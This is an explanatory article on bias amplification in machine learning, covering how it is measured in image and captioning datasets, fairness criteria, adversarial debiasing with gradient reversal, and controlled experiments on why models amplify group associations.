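# Bias Amplification in Machine Learning and Whether Adversarial Training Reduces It in Practice

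## What bias amplification is and what adversarial training means

Bias amplification is a fault in machine learning models, which learn to make predictions from examples. It occurs when a model's outputs link a group of people and an outcome more strongly than its training data do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a way to measure the effect in image recognition. In that study, men made up 87.8% of the people tuning something in the training photographs, but the trained model predicted that everyone tuning something was a man.

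Adversarial training is one proposed remedy. While the main model trains, a second network learns to predict each person's group from what the main model produces, and the main model learns to remove the information that makes this prediction possible. People use "bias" for several faults and "adversarial training" for two methods, so it helps to define both terms before looking at any results.

### Amplified bias and inherited bias

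Suppose a dataset has 100 records of some outcome, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and a model must predict each record's group from other features that carry almost no information about it. A model that predicted A at random 70% of the time would reproduce the proportions in the data and be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the records. A model that always predicted A would be right on 70%. Training rewards accuracy, so it favors always predicting A, which turns a 70/30 split in the data into 100/0 in the predictions.

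*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a version of this mathematically for the most accurate classifier possible. It counts classes instead of the groups in the toy case, but the mechanism is the same. If one class makes up three quarters of the data, and the averages of the two classes are half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate classifier puts nearly everything in the larger class. Any correction of this kind of amplification reduces accuracy, but other kinds have other causes and may be removable without losing accuracy.

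If the toy model's predictions had come out at 70/30, its bias would be inherited, because the model would reproduce the link between group and outcome as strongly as it appears in the data. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) use a scale on which zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, and a negative value means that the model reduces the bias. They warn that predictions with a score of zero can still be biased. Whether bias is inherited or amplified also affects where to look for a fix, which is why *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) separates the associations that a medical language model generates itself from those already in its training text.

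When bias amplification is measured against correct labels, it consists entirely of errors, so a model that made no errors would show no amplification (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021, *Directional Bias Amplification*). Errors amplify bias only when they fall in a particular pattern. In the automated scoring of English language learners, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) traces amplification to undeserved low scores that go mostly to the learners and undeserved high scores that go mostly to other students.

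Wang and Russakovsky also distinguish two directions of influence. If women paint more often than men in a set of pictures, a model may be more likely to predict "painting" because the person is a woman, or "woman" because the person is painting. The 70/30 case above is the second kind, and it cannot occur in a product that never predicts anyone's group. For loans or diagnoses, the influence of group on outcome matters more. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B have the outcome, and group is the only informative feature. The most accurate rule then predicts the outcome for everyone in A and no one in B, which widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 100.

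All this presupposes something to compare the outputs with, and the choice is not always obvious. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on pairings of occupations and pronouns. Predicting the pronoun from the occupation, it scored 0.137 for amplification against a baseline in which "he" and "she" are equally common, 0.037 against English Wikipedia (part of the training text of the underlying model), and −0.125 against US labor statistics. These are the same outputs each time. (The term has a separate use as well. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) applies it to a single model, trained on pooled data, whose error gap between groups exceeds the gap between separate models trained on each group.)

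### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a group characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not influence the prediction. Deleting its column from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, mostly does not work because other features, called proxies, still reveal the attribute.

Some proxies are single features, such as the name on a résumé. Others are combinations of features, such as a person's browsing history, an example given in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) describes a standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race using only surname and location. Photographs also contain proxies. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues observe in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) that blurring every face would still leave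 clothing associated with gender, such as ties and dresses.

The Adult dataset, a collection of US census records used to train models to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, shows how hard it is to remove sensitive information by deleting columns. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) removed the gender column but noted that the marital status column still contained the categories "husband" and "wife". *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) removed both the sensitive features and the features highly correlated with them. Classifiers could still predict the sensitive characteristics from the remaining data, and the models trained to predict income performed worse.

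Deleting the protected attribute's column can even remove the information a model needs to correct for bias. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) built a small artificial dataset with a protected attribute r, equal to 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that is one unit higher on average when r is 1. An ordinary model gave u and r weights of 0.7 each. Without r, a model would still pick up the group difference through u. A model trained to make predictions independent of r gave u a weight of +0.6 and r a weight of −0.6. In effect, it subtracted the group's contribution from the measurement, which it could do only because r was an input.

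### Three fairness criteria

"Independent of the protected attribute" is one of several things that fairness might mean. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the model's prediction, Z for the protected attribute and P for probability, with 1 for a positive outcome or prediction and 0 for a negative one. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so that each group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

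P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B)

Under demographic parity, a bank that approves 60% of applicants from group A must also approve 60% from group B, regardless of repayment records. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider this a poor standard because it allows a bank to approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often they repay.

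They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only people who have the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = B), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, which a perfect predictor satisfies. Equality of opportunity is a weaker version that applies the requirement to only one value of the true outcome y. Hardt and colleagues chose y = 1, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. Zhang and colleagues allow either value. Choosing y = 0 equalizes the false positive rate, which suits cases where the harm comes from wrongly flagging someone. They also note that demographic parity and equalized odds are generally incompatible.

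None of these criteria sets the acceptable level of bias at the level in the training data, so a model can fail all of them without amplifying bias. Here is an example with 100 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 70 | 30 |
| Model predicts the outcome | 70 | 30 |
| Of these predictions, correct | 60 | 20 |
| Of these predictions, wrong | 10 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 30 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
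| False negative rate | 10 of 70 (14%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The predictions match the data exactly, at 70 and 30, and the model is correct for 80% of each group. But the positive rates differ between the groups, which violates demographic parity. Both error rates also differ, which violates equalized odds and, whichever error rate is used to define it, equality of opportunity. Someone without the outcome is more than twice as likely to receive a false positive in group A as in group B.

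Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold for calling someone high risk, but at every realistic threshold the false positive rates of the two racial groups they compared were far apart. The labels in this setting typically come from arrest records, which carry any bias in the arrests, so matching them is a doubtful aim. Dehdashtian and colleagues make the general point that removing amplification only reduces a model's bias to the level of its training set.

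### Two methods called adversarial training

In much of machine learning, adversarial training has nothing to do with demographic groups. It means perturbation training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) is an early source. It uses a quick recipe for such inputs: nudge every input value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its general form:

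min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. S is the set of permitted alterations, such as changes to an image too slight for a person to notice, and E is the average over the data. The inner part finds the alteration δ that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This is meant to protect the model against tampered inputs. The formula includes no protected attribute, so any effect on group disparities would be a side effect.

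Adversarial debiasing also uses two opposing objectives, hence the shared name, but the adversary is a network and does not alter the inputs. This network is trained to predict the protected attribute, while the main model is trained to make that prediction fail. The debate over whether adversarial training reduces bias amplification is mainly about adversarial debiasing.

Adversarial training belongs to the largest group of bias remedies, those that intervene during training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on reducing bias. Of these, 212 use methods that intervene during training, 123 use methods that change the data beforehand, and 56 use methods that adjust a finished model, with some using more than one type.

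### How adversarial debiasing works

The technique comes from domain adaptation, the problem of training a model on one kind of data and using it on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted to train image classifiers on plentiful labeled pictures, such as synthetic ones, and apply them to unlabeled real pictures. They trained the model to learn internal features from which a second classifier could not tell the two kinds of picture apart. The same method can hide a protected attribute if the second classifier is trained to predict group membership instead of the kind of picture. Edwards and Storkey (2015) made this change early on, in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They credited work by Ganin and colleagues as their inspiration and traced the underlying idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

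The main model, or predictor, has the usual job of predicting the outcome, with a loss L_P. The adversary takes the predictor's output, or its internal features, and predicts the protected attribute, with a loss L_A. The adversary adjusts its weights to make L_A small. The predictor adjusts its own weights to minimize

L_P − λ L_A

so it benefits from accurate predictions and from the adversary's mistakes. The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy the predictor gives up to defeat the adversary. At zero, the predictor trains as if the adversary did not exist. Set very high, it invites a useless solution, since a predictor that gives everyone the same answer reveals nothing about anyone's group. Edwards and Storkey identified this trap in their own version and kept other terms in the loss to avoid it.

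Ganin and Lempitsky found a simple way to do adversarial training with ordinary training software. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, in which the software passes gradients backward through the network after each batch of examples to show how each weight should change to reduce the loss. Ganin and Lempitsky inserted a gradient reversal layer between the shared features and the adversary. On the forward pass, the layer passes the features to the adversary unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The adversary's own weights therefore change to lower its loss, while the layers that produce the features change to raise it. Without the sign flip, training would make the groups easier to tell apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) presents a slightly later version in which the layer multiplies by −1 and λ weights the loss separately.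 Zhang and colleagues omit the layer and instead change the predictor's update rule to raise the adversary's loss, with an extra term that keeps the predictor's own learning from accidentally lowering it.

According to Edwards and Storkey, an adversary that is too good gives the predictor only weak gradients to learn from, and one that is too poor gives it uninformative gradients. They tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the predictor's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes helped.

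The data the adversary receives determines which fairness criterion it enforces. An adversary that receives only the prediction enforces demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, it enforces equalized odds, because the prediction then helps it only by revealing information about the group that the true outcome does not already contain. For equality of opportunity, Zhang and colleagues train the adversary only on examples with the chosen outcome. In practice, researchers often do not choose the criterion deliberately. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) observes that most debiasing work in language processing is motivated by equal opportunity, yet the standard adversary ignores the true outcome and so corresponds to demographic parity.

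The choice of fairness criterion also affects amplification. Suppose equalized odds holds, with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f in both groups. If a share p of a group has the outcome, the model gives positive predictions to t·p + f·(1 − p) of that group. The gap between the groups' prediction rates is then (t − f) times the gap in the data. Since t − f cannot exceed 1, the model cannot widen the gap. Demographic parity removes the gap entirely, including any part inherited from biased data, but this lowers accuracy wherever the groups truly differ. Under equality of opportunity, the gap can still widen. In the groups of the table above, a model could correctly identify everyone who has the outcome, but also wrongly give positive predictions to the other 30 people in group A and to no one else in group B. The true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, but the gap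 would grow from 40 points to 70.

These guarantees depend on the adversary being strong enough to find any remaining link and on the two networks converging to a stable solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is hard to guarantee, in theory and in practice.

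## Gender in photographs of everyday activities: how amplification was first measured

Testing whether adversarial training reduces bias amplification requires a way to measure amplification. Zhao and colleagues proposed the first measure in 2017, using two collections of photographs. Most later measures correct or extend theirs.

In imSitu, each photograph has labels for an activity and for the people and things involved in it, and the model must predict all of these from the image. A picture might be labeled "cooking", with "woman" as the agent, the person doing it. Zhao and colleagues dropped activities that people do not usually perform, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. In COCO, the model predicts the objects in a scene and the gender of the person. COCO has no gender labels, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from captions that people had written for each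 image, and discarded images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. This left 66 kinds of object that appeared often enough with people. Both tasks treat gender as binary and rely on annotators' perception of it, a simplification that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

The models for both tasks score combinations of labels. This helps them recognize objects, since a half-hidden object in a cooking scene is more likely to be a spatula. It also lets them use the cooking as evidence that the cook is a woman.

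### The bias score

For an activity or object o and a gender g, the bias score is the share of o's appearances that involve g:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Here c counts how often the two labels occur together. With two genders, a score above 1/2 means that o leans toward g. Write b\* for the score in the training labels and b̃ for the score in the model's predictions on new images. The mean amplification adds up the changes for every pair that leaned toward a gender in training, and divides by the number of activities or objects, |O|:

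mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], over all pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1/2

In the training photographs, men fill 33% of the agent roles for cooking and women 67%. In the model's predictions, men fill 16% and women 84%. The amplification for cooking is the increase in women's share, 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The gap between women and men doubles from 34 percentage points to 68.

On images held back from training, amplification averaged 0.050, or five percentage points, across all imSitu verbs. Only 45.75% of verbs showed any amplification, so the average reflects large shifts in a minority of them. For example, men made up 40.2% of the people serving in the training images but only 12.2% in the predictions. Amplification was greater for verbs that were already heavily skewed, averaging 0.072 among those with a training score above 0.7 toward either gender. On COCO, amplification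 averaged 0.036 across all objects and 0.081 across the heavily skewed ones, and 65.67% of objects showed some amplification.

### Correcting the ratios after training

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Reducing Bias Amplification (RBA), which adjusts the trained model's predicted labels so that the gender ratio for each activity across the whole test set stays within 0.05 of the ratio in the training data. For cooking, men would have to make up between 28% and 38% of the predicted cooks. RBA doesn't use an adversary or change the model's weights.

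A single photograph cannot meet or break such a rule, so the method must choose labels for all the test images together. It looks for the set of labels with the highest total score among those that satisfy every ratio. With thousands of images this is too hard to solve directly. Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique in optimization, turns each rule into a price for breaking it:

1. Set every price to zero and let the model label each image as usual.
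2. Count the predicted men and women for each activity and compare the ratios with the limits.
3. Raise the price of each broken rule in proportion to how badly the predictions break it. Lower the price of a rule that they satisfy with room to spare, though never below zero.
4. Label every image again with the prices included in the scores, and repeat until all the ratios are within limits or 100 rounds have passed.

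Suppose the model labels 100 images as cooking and predicts a male agent in 16 of them. The lower limit is 28, so the predictions fall short by 12. Zhao and colleagues multiply this shortfall by 0.1 to get a penalty weight of 1.2. The rule is 0.28 × (men + women) − men ≤ 0, so each predicted woman adds 0.28 to the left side and each predicted man subtracts 0.72. With a weight of 1.2, "woman cooking" loses 0.28 × 1.2 points in every image and "man cooking" gains 0.72 × 1.2. This shifts the balance by 1.2 points toward "man", and the images on which the model was almost undecided change first.

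On the test images, RBA cut mean amplification by 40.5% for imSitu, from 0.042 to 0.025, and by 47.5% for COCO, from 0.040 to 0.021. Accuracy barely fell, from 24.14% to 24.01% on imSitu and from 45.40% to 45.38% on COCO. But many ratios were still out of bounds when the procedure stopped. The number of verbs outside the limits fell only from 149 to 102, and the share of men among predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%.

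RBA also needs a large batch of images at once, so it cannot help a product that receives one photograph at a time and has no ratio to correct. It assumes that new photographs have the same gender ratios as the training set. It also fails under a later measure based on leakage, which is how accurately a separate classifier recovers gender from the model's outputs.

### Base rates and direction

Wang and Russakovsky reexamined the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released and found a simpler fix. The model had labeled 75.6% of the people as men, when 71.2% were. Adjusting the threshold for predicting "man" until the totals matched cut the amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, far below the level RBA reached. Most of the amplification on COCO therefore came from a general tendency to predict too many men, which has little to do with particular objects such as keyboards or forks.

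The original score also doesn't account for base rates, the overall proportions of each group. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so most objects appear more often with men. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, and because that is more than half, the original score counts ovens as associated with men. But men are 71% of the people overall, so they are underrepresented with ovens, which are actually associated with women. The model strengthened that association by predicting fewer men with ovens, yet the score for ovens was −0.10, which wrongly indicates that the bias shrank.

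A third problem is that the score does not separate the protected attribute's influence on the task prediction (here, recognizing the object or activity) from the task's influence on the attribute prediction. Men were 70% of the people with keyboards in the COCO labels and 83% in the predictions. When Wang and Russakovsky compared these predictions with the correct labels, they found that the model detected keyboards in 0.20% of the images of men, although 0.32% contained one, so the presence of a man was not causing it to predict extra keyboards. However, it labeled 78% of the people with keyboards as men. The fault was in the gender prediction, so improving the object detector would not have fixed it.

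Their replacement, directional bias amplification, produces a separate number for each direction. For every group a and task t, it takes a change Δ and a sign s, and averages s × Δ over all pairs:

- Attribute to task: Δ = P(model predicts t | person is in a) − P(t is correct | person is in a)
- Task to attribute: Δ = P(model predicts a | t is correct) − P(person is in a | t is correct)

The sign s is +1 if a and t occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance (P(a, t) > P(a) × P(t)), and −1 otherwise. A positive result means that the model strengthened the links in its training data, including those where a group does something less often than chance would predict. Unlike the original score, the directional score requires correct labels for the test images.

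The two metrics can disagree completely, as in this example from Wang and Russakovsky, with painting as the task.

| | Group 1 (90 people) | Group 2 (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Painting, according to the labels | 30 | 20 |
| Painting, according to the model | 0 | 30 |

In this example, the model always identifies the group correctly. A third of group 1 paints, compared with two thirds of group 2, so painting is linked to group 2. But under the original score, painting counts as linked to group 1, because that group supplies 30 of the 50 painters, or 0.6. In the predictions, group 1 supplies none of the 30 painters, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias. The model actually widened the difference between the groups, raising group 2's rate of painting from two thirds to 1 and lowering group 1's from one third to 0. The directional score from attribute to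 task is +0.333. From task to attribute it is zero, because the model made no errors about group.

In a real model, fully masking the people in COCO photographs reduced amplification in one direction and increased it in the other. Amplification from attribute to task fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, because the model could no longer see whether a man or a woman was present. Amplification from task to attribute rose from 0.0267 to 0.0491, because the surroundings were the only remaining clue to gender. The original score rose from 0.0101 to 0.0193, which hides the fall in amplification from attribute to task.

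### Advice on using the metric

These differences are small, and amplification varies from one training run to the next. Models are trained for accuracy, so two runs that differ only in their random starting point can be equally accurate but differ in bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each to predict whether celebrities in photographs were young or had a big nose. The designs kept the same ranking on accuracy, but their confidence intervals for amplification overlapped, so the experiment could not show that any design was fairer. The researchers recommend always reporting these intervals, and found that 25 of 48 fairness papers from leading conferences had left them out. The 2017 results also lack them. If a debiasing method slightly reduces amplification in a single run, the reduction may be due to chance.

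They also advise against predicting sensitive attributes unless an application needs it. A captioning system can write "person", which eliminates all amplification from task to attribute. Researchers still need group labels to measure amplification from attribute to task, ideally based on what people say about themselves. Correcting only the gender words can also make the rest of a caption more stereotyped, as happened in several examples with Equalizer, a captioning system designed to get those words right.

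### Later corrections

Averages can hide large changes that cancel out. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) trained a model in which one association rose by 0.61 and another fell by 0.60, giving an overall score near zero. They instead take the absolute value of each change, so that zero is clearly the ideal score, and they also measure amplification for combinations of labels. In imSitu, unloading and indoor scenes each skew male, but unloading indoors skews female because the pictures show women with laundry and dishes. Some remedies aimed at single labels increased amplification for combinations. But absolute values make a reduction in bias look the same as an increase, as Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) point out in *DPA*.

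Tokas, Nair and Kerner also examined datasets in which every object appears equally often with men and women. On such data, the original score and the directional score from task to attribute are both zero however the model behaves. The original score counts only object-gender pairs in which the object appears more often with that gender, and there are none. The directional score gives both genders the same sign, so an equal fall in predicted women cancels any rise in predicted men. A model can still pick up gender from things that nobody labeled, such as hairnets in pictures of cooking. As the researchers covered more of each person in a balanced part of COCO, the model relied increasingly on the background to predict gender, but both scores stayed at zero.

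Tokas and colleagues' own metric, DPA, uses small classifiers trained to predict the task from the attribute, or the attribute from the task, first with the correct labels and then with the model's predictions. DPA is the difference between the two performances divided by their sum. It rose from 0.023 to 0.104 in the masking test. But DPA is poorly suited to some data. If an employer hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women, the hiring rates are equal, and the directional score correctly shows no bias in the data. DPA shows bias because the four combinations of gender and outcome are unequal in size. A classifier could guess "rejected" for everyone and be right 75% of the time without using gender. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional score for such cases.

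Captions need a different approach, since "he has a ball" and "he does not have a ball" contain the same gender and object. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, hide the gender words in a caption and train a classifier to guess the gender from the rest. They compare captions by people with captions by models, and do the same in reverse with the object words hidden. Across 13 captioning models, all had lower bias than the human captions from gender to object, and eight had higher bias from object to gender. (Three of the models had not trained on these human captions, so their scores are not amplification in the strict sense.)

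Adding Equalizer to a captioning model lowered object-to-gender amplification from 27.4 to 25.5, on a scale from −100 to 100, but raised gender-to-object amplification from −43.7 to −8.9. A negative score means less bias than in the human captions, so the model with Equalizer still did not amplify bias in that direction. However, Equalizer undid most of the reduction that the model had achieved without it.

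Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, also makes amplification harder to measure. Suppose women are 67% of the cooks in the training photographs but 80% in the test photographs. Under the original formula, a model that made no errors would still have an amplification score of 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) found that existing metrics become unreliable under such shifts and when some subgroups are much larger than others. They propose a scaled metric to separate the model's contribution to amplification from that of the change in data.

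For scoring English language learners, *BRIDGE the Gap* keeps only the direction from attribute to task. It subtracts the gap between groups in the labels from the gap in the predictions. The resulting difference is easier to interpret than the averages above.

### Training data as the standard

All these metrics compare a model's predictions with labels supplied by people, because the comparison shows the direction of the model's errors. If 75% of the women in a dataset are painting, a model might predict 85% or 65%, and the difference in accuracy between men and women could be the same either way. Measuring amplification distinguishes the two cases. Wang and Russakovsky argue that this distinction matters because some errors repeat an old stereotype, as when a model wrongly labels women as cooking, and patterns in the data often show which errors those are. They recommend the metric for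 tasks where the labels are known to be true and worth matching, such as detecting automated social media accounts without penalizing names from certain regions.

Decisions about people often lack such labels. A court does not learn whether a defendant it kept in jail would have reoffended, and a bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a model trained on records of these decisions can inherit their bias and be wrongly called fair.

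Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make a related objection in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied causal methods to the data behind it and found that common prediction models worsen the racial bias in those data. Whether amplification appears at all can therefore depend on how it is measured. They also reject the arrest records as a standard because nobody has reliable data on who committed crimes, so a fairness constraint that lowers accuracy on those records may be correcting a distortion in them.

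Labels for photographs are more trustworthy, since an annotator can see whether someone is cooking, but they do not show how often men ought to appear as cooks. If RBA had worked perfectly, it would have restored men's share of the cooks to about a third, the proportion in a set of pictures gathered from the web. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that any judgment of bias presupposes a normative baseline, and that a model can do harm by accurately reproducing a common association. On that view, choosing the training data as the baseline is a moral decision that someone has to defend for each use.

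## Controlled experiments on why models amplify

The results on imSitu and COCO show that models amplify bias, but it is hard to find out why from ordinary photographs. Gender correlates with clothing, setting and the photographer's choices, and researchers can't change one of these while holding the others fixed. They have therefore built artificial datasets in which they set the bias themselves, and mathematical models simple enough to solve.

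Besides the pull toward the more common answer in the 70/30 example, this work points to four other causes: a group that is easier to recognize than the outcome, too little data for the number of features, too few examples of one group, and a single model for groups that follow different patterns. Adversarial debiasing hides the protected attribute, so it should help only where amplification depends on the model detecting the group.

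### A group that is easy to recognize

Hall and colleagues used three standard collections of small images: Fashion MNIST, which shows clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals and objects. They randomly labeled half of the categories positive and half negative, and trained networks to predict the label. To create groups, they inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion doesn't change what an image shows, and networks detect it easily, with 100% accuracy on Fashion MNIST and 96% on CIFAR-100.

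A number ε between 0 and 1/2 sets the bias. The researchers inverted each positive image with probability 1/2 − ε and each negative image with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0.3, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. A model that based its predictions only on whether an image was inverted would be right 80% of the time and would turn the 80/20 split into 100/0. It would score 0.2 on the directional attribute-to-task measure that Hall and colleagues used.

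Amplification generally grew with the bias in the training data until that bias was almost complete. At ε = 0 there was nothing to amplify, and at ε = 1/2 there was no room left. The researchers then varied the networks and their training on CIFAR-100:

- **Capacity.** They tried networks of 8 to 110 layers, changed the width of the layers, and changed the regularization, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and rose in both directions. Their explanation is that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a large one can use the inversion as well as the object to become more confident.
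- **Regularization and accuracy.** The regularization strength that gave the best accuracy was 0.00019, and the one that gave the least amplification was 0.00052. Tuning a model for accuracy alone can therefore leave some avoidable amplification.
- **Training-set size.** Beyond a certain size, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also reduced it, probably because the networks memorized accidents of the sample and never learned the bias.
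- **Overconfidence.** A model is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Among high-capacity networks, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among low-capacity ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose. Overconfidence is therefore an unreliable warning sign.
- **Training time.** Amplification was strongest early in the 500 passes through the data and then declined, with small increases each time the researchers reduced the size of the training steps.

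The networks quickly became accurate on images whose group was the usual one for their label, but improved slowly on the exceptions. Hall and colleagues suspected that amplification peaked early because the networks learned the inversion first, since it was easier to recognize than the object. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the networks had to predict the inversion and the objects defined the groups. Early in training, the networks then reduced the bias instead of amplifying it.

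In a second test, they blended two CIFAR-10 photographs into each image, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group was hard to see, the networks reduced the bias. Once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, amplification began to rise. These two experiments are the best evidence for the explanation, although they cover only image tasks with two classes and two groups.

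Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, derived a similar order of events mathematically. They studied a linear classifier that learns from two clusters of data, one per group. The same rule determines the correct label in both clusters, but group membership also happens to predict the label fairly well. The time needed to learn each cue is proportional to:

- Group cue: 1 / [η(v + Δ)]
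- True rule: 1 / (ηΔ)

Here η is the learning rate, v measures how far apart the groups are, and Δ is the spread within each group. In one of their examples, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier learns the group cue 161 times as fast. That cue alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The classifier later switches to the true rule, but the networks in Hall and colleagues' experiments still amplified bias at the end of training.

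Hiding the group should work best against this cause. Inversion carries no information about the object, so a network could not use inversion if it could not detect it. However, *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports disappointing results from trying this in a very similar setting. The groups were color and grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 images. In training, five of the ten categories were 95% color and the other five were 95% grayscale, while the test images were balanced.

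An ordinary network was 88.5% accurate and had a bias of 0.074, on a scale where zero means that every predicted category contains equal numbers of color and grayscale images. Two versions of adversarial training lowered accuracy to about 84% and raised the bias to 0.094 and 0.101. (Because the test images were balanced, this score shows how much the predictions depend on color, and is not a measure of amplification in the strict sense.)

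An attacker could still identify the group 78.2% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 99.0% before and 50% by guessing. The researchers also trained a network only on color images, so that it had no bias to learn. A simple classifier could still use that network's features to tell color from grayscale with 82% accuracy. Features that help recognize objects also reveal the group, which may explain why removing the group information made recognition worse.

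### Weak features that add up

The unavoidable over-prediction of the larger class that Leino and colleagues derived has an exact formula. If the features in both classes follow bell curves of the same shape, the most accurate classifier predicts the larger class in this share of cases:

1 − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / D

Here p is the true share of the larger class, D is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When p is 75%, raising D from 0.5 to 2 lowers the predicted share of the larger class from 98.8% to 78.6%. More informative features therefore reduce this kind of amplification. Hiding a protected attribute removes information, so it helps only where the attribute itself skews the predictions, and even then it lowers accuracy somewhat.

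Another kind of amplification is avoidable. When training data are scarce, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights step by step, gives too much weight to weakly predictive features. If most of these features point to the same class, the model predicts that class too often, even when both classes are equally common.

Here is an example, adapted from Leino and colleagues' artificial data. Two classes are equally common. One strong feature, x₁, averages 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, and another, x₂, does the reverse. Both have a standard deviation of 1. There are also 100 weak features, each averaging 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0 but with a standard deviation of 10, so that any one of them is nearly useless. The best classifier predicts class 1 when this score is above zero:

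x₁ − x₂ + 0.01 × (sum of the weak features) − 0.5

Now suppose that training gives each weak feature a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.01, and that everything else stays the same.

| | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in class 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Average score in class 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Class 1 examples misclassified | 19% | 15% |
| Class 0 examples misclassified | 19% | 33% |
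| Share of predictions for class 1 | 50% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 76% |

The extra weight raises the average score in class 1 but not in class 0, so zero is no longer halfway between the classes. It also adds noise to every score, which pushes many class 0 scores above zero. If half of the weak features had pointed to each class, the two shifts would have balanced and each class would still have received 50% of the predictions.

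In Leino and colleagues' simulations, the bias grew with the number of weak features favoring the same class and shrank with more training data. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, consistently produced the bias, while some other methods of fitting the same kinds of model produced less of it.

They proposed two remedies, both based on how much each feature influences the model's output. Feature parity removes the least influential features pointing to the favored class until each class has the same number. The "experts" method keeps only the most influential features in each direction and sets the other weights to zero. It chooses how many to keep by minimizing bias without reducing accuracy on the training data. In deep networks, they applied both methods to the features entering the last layer. The experts method usually worked better. The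 table gives some of its results, where bias is the number of percentage points by which a class's predicted share exceeds its true share.

| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Celebrity photographs (deep network) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
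| Artificial data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

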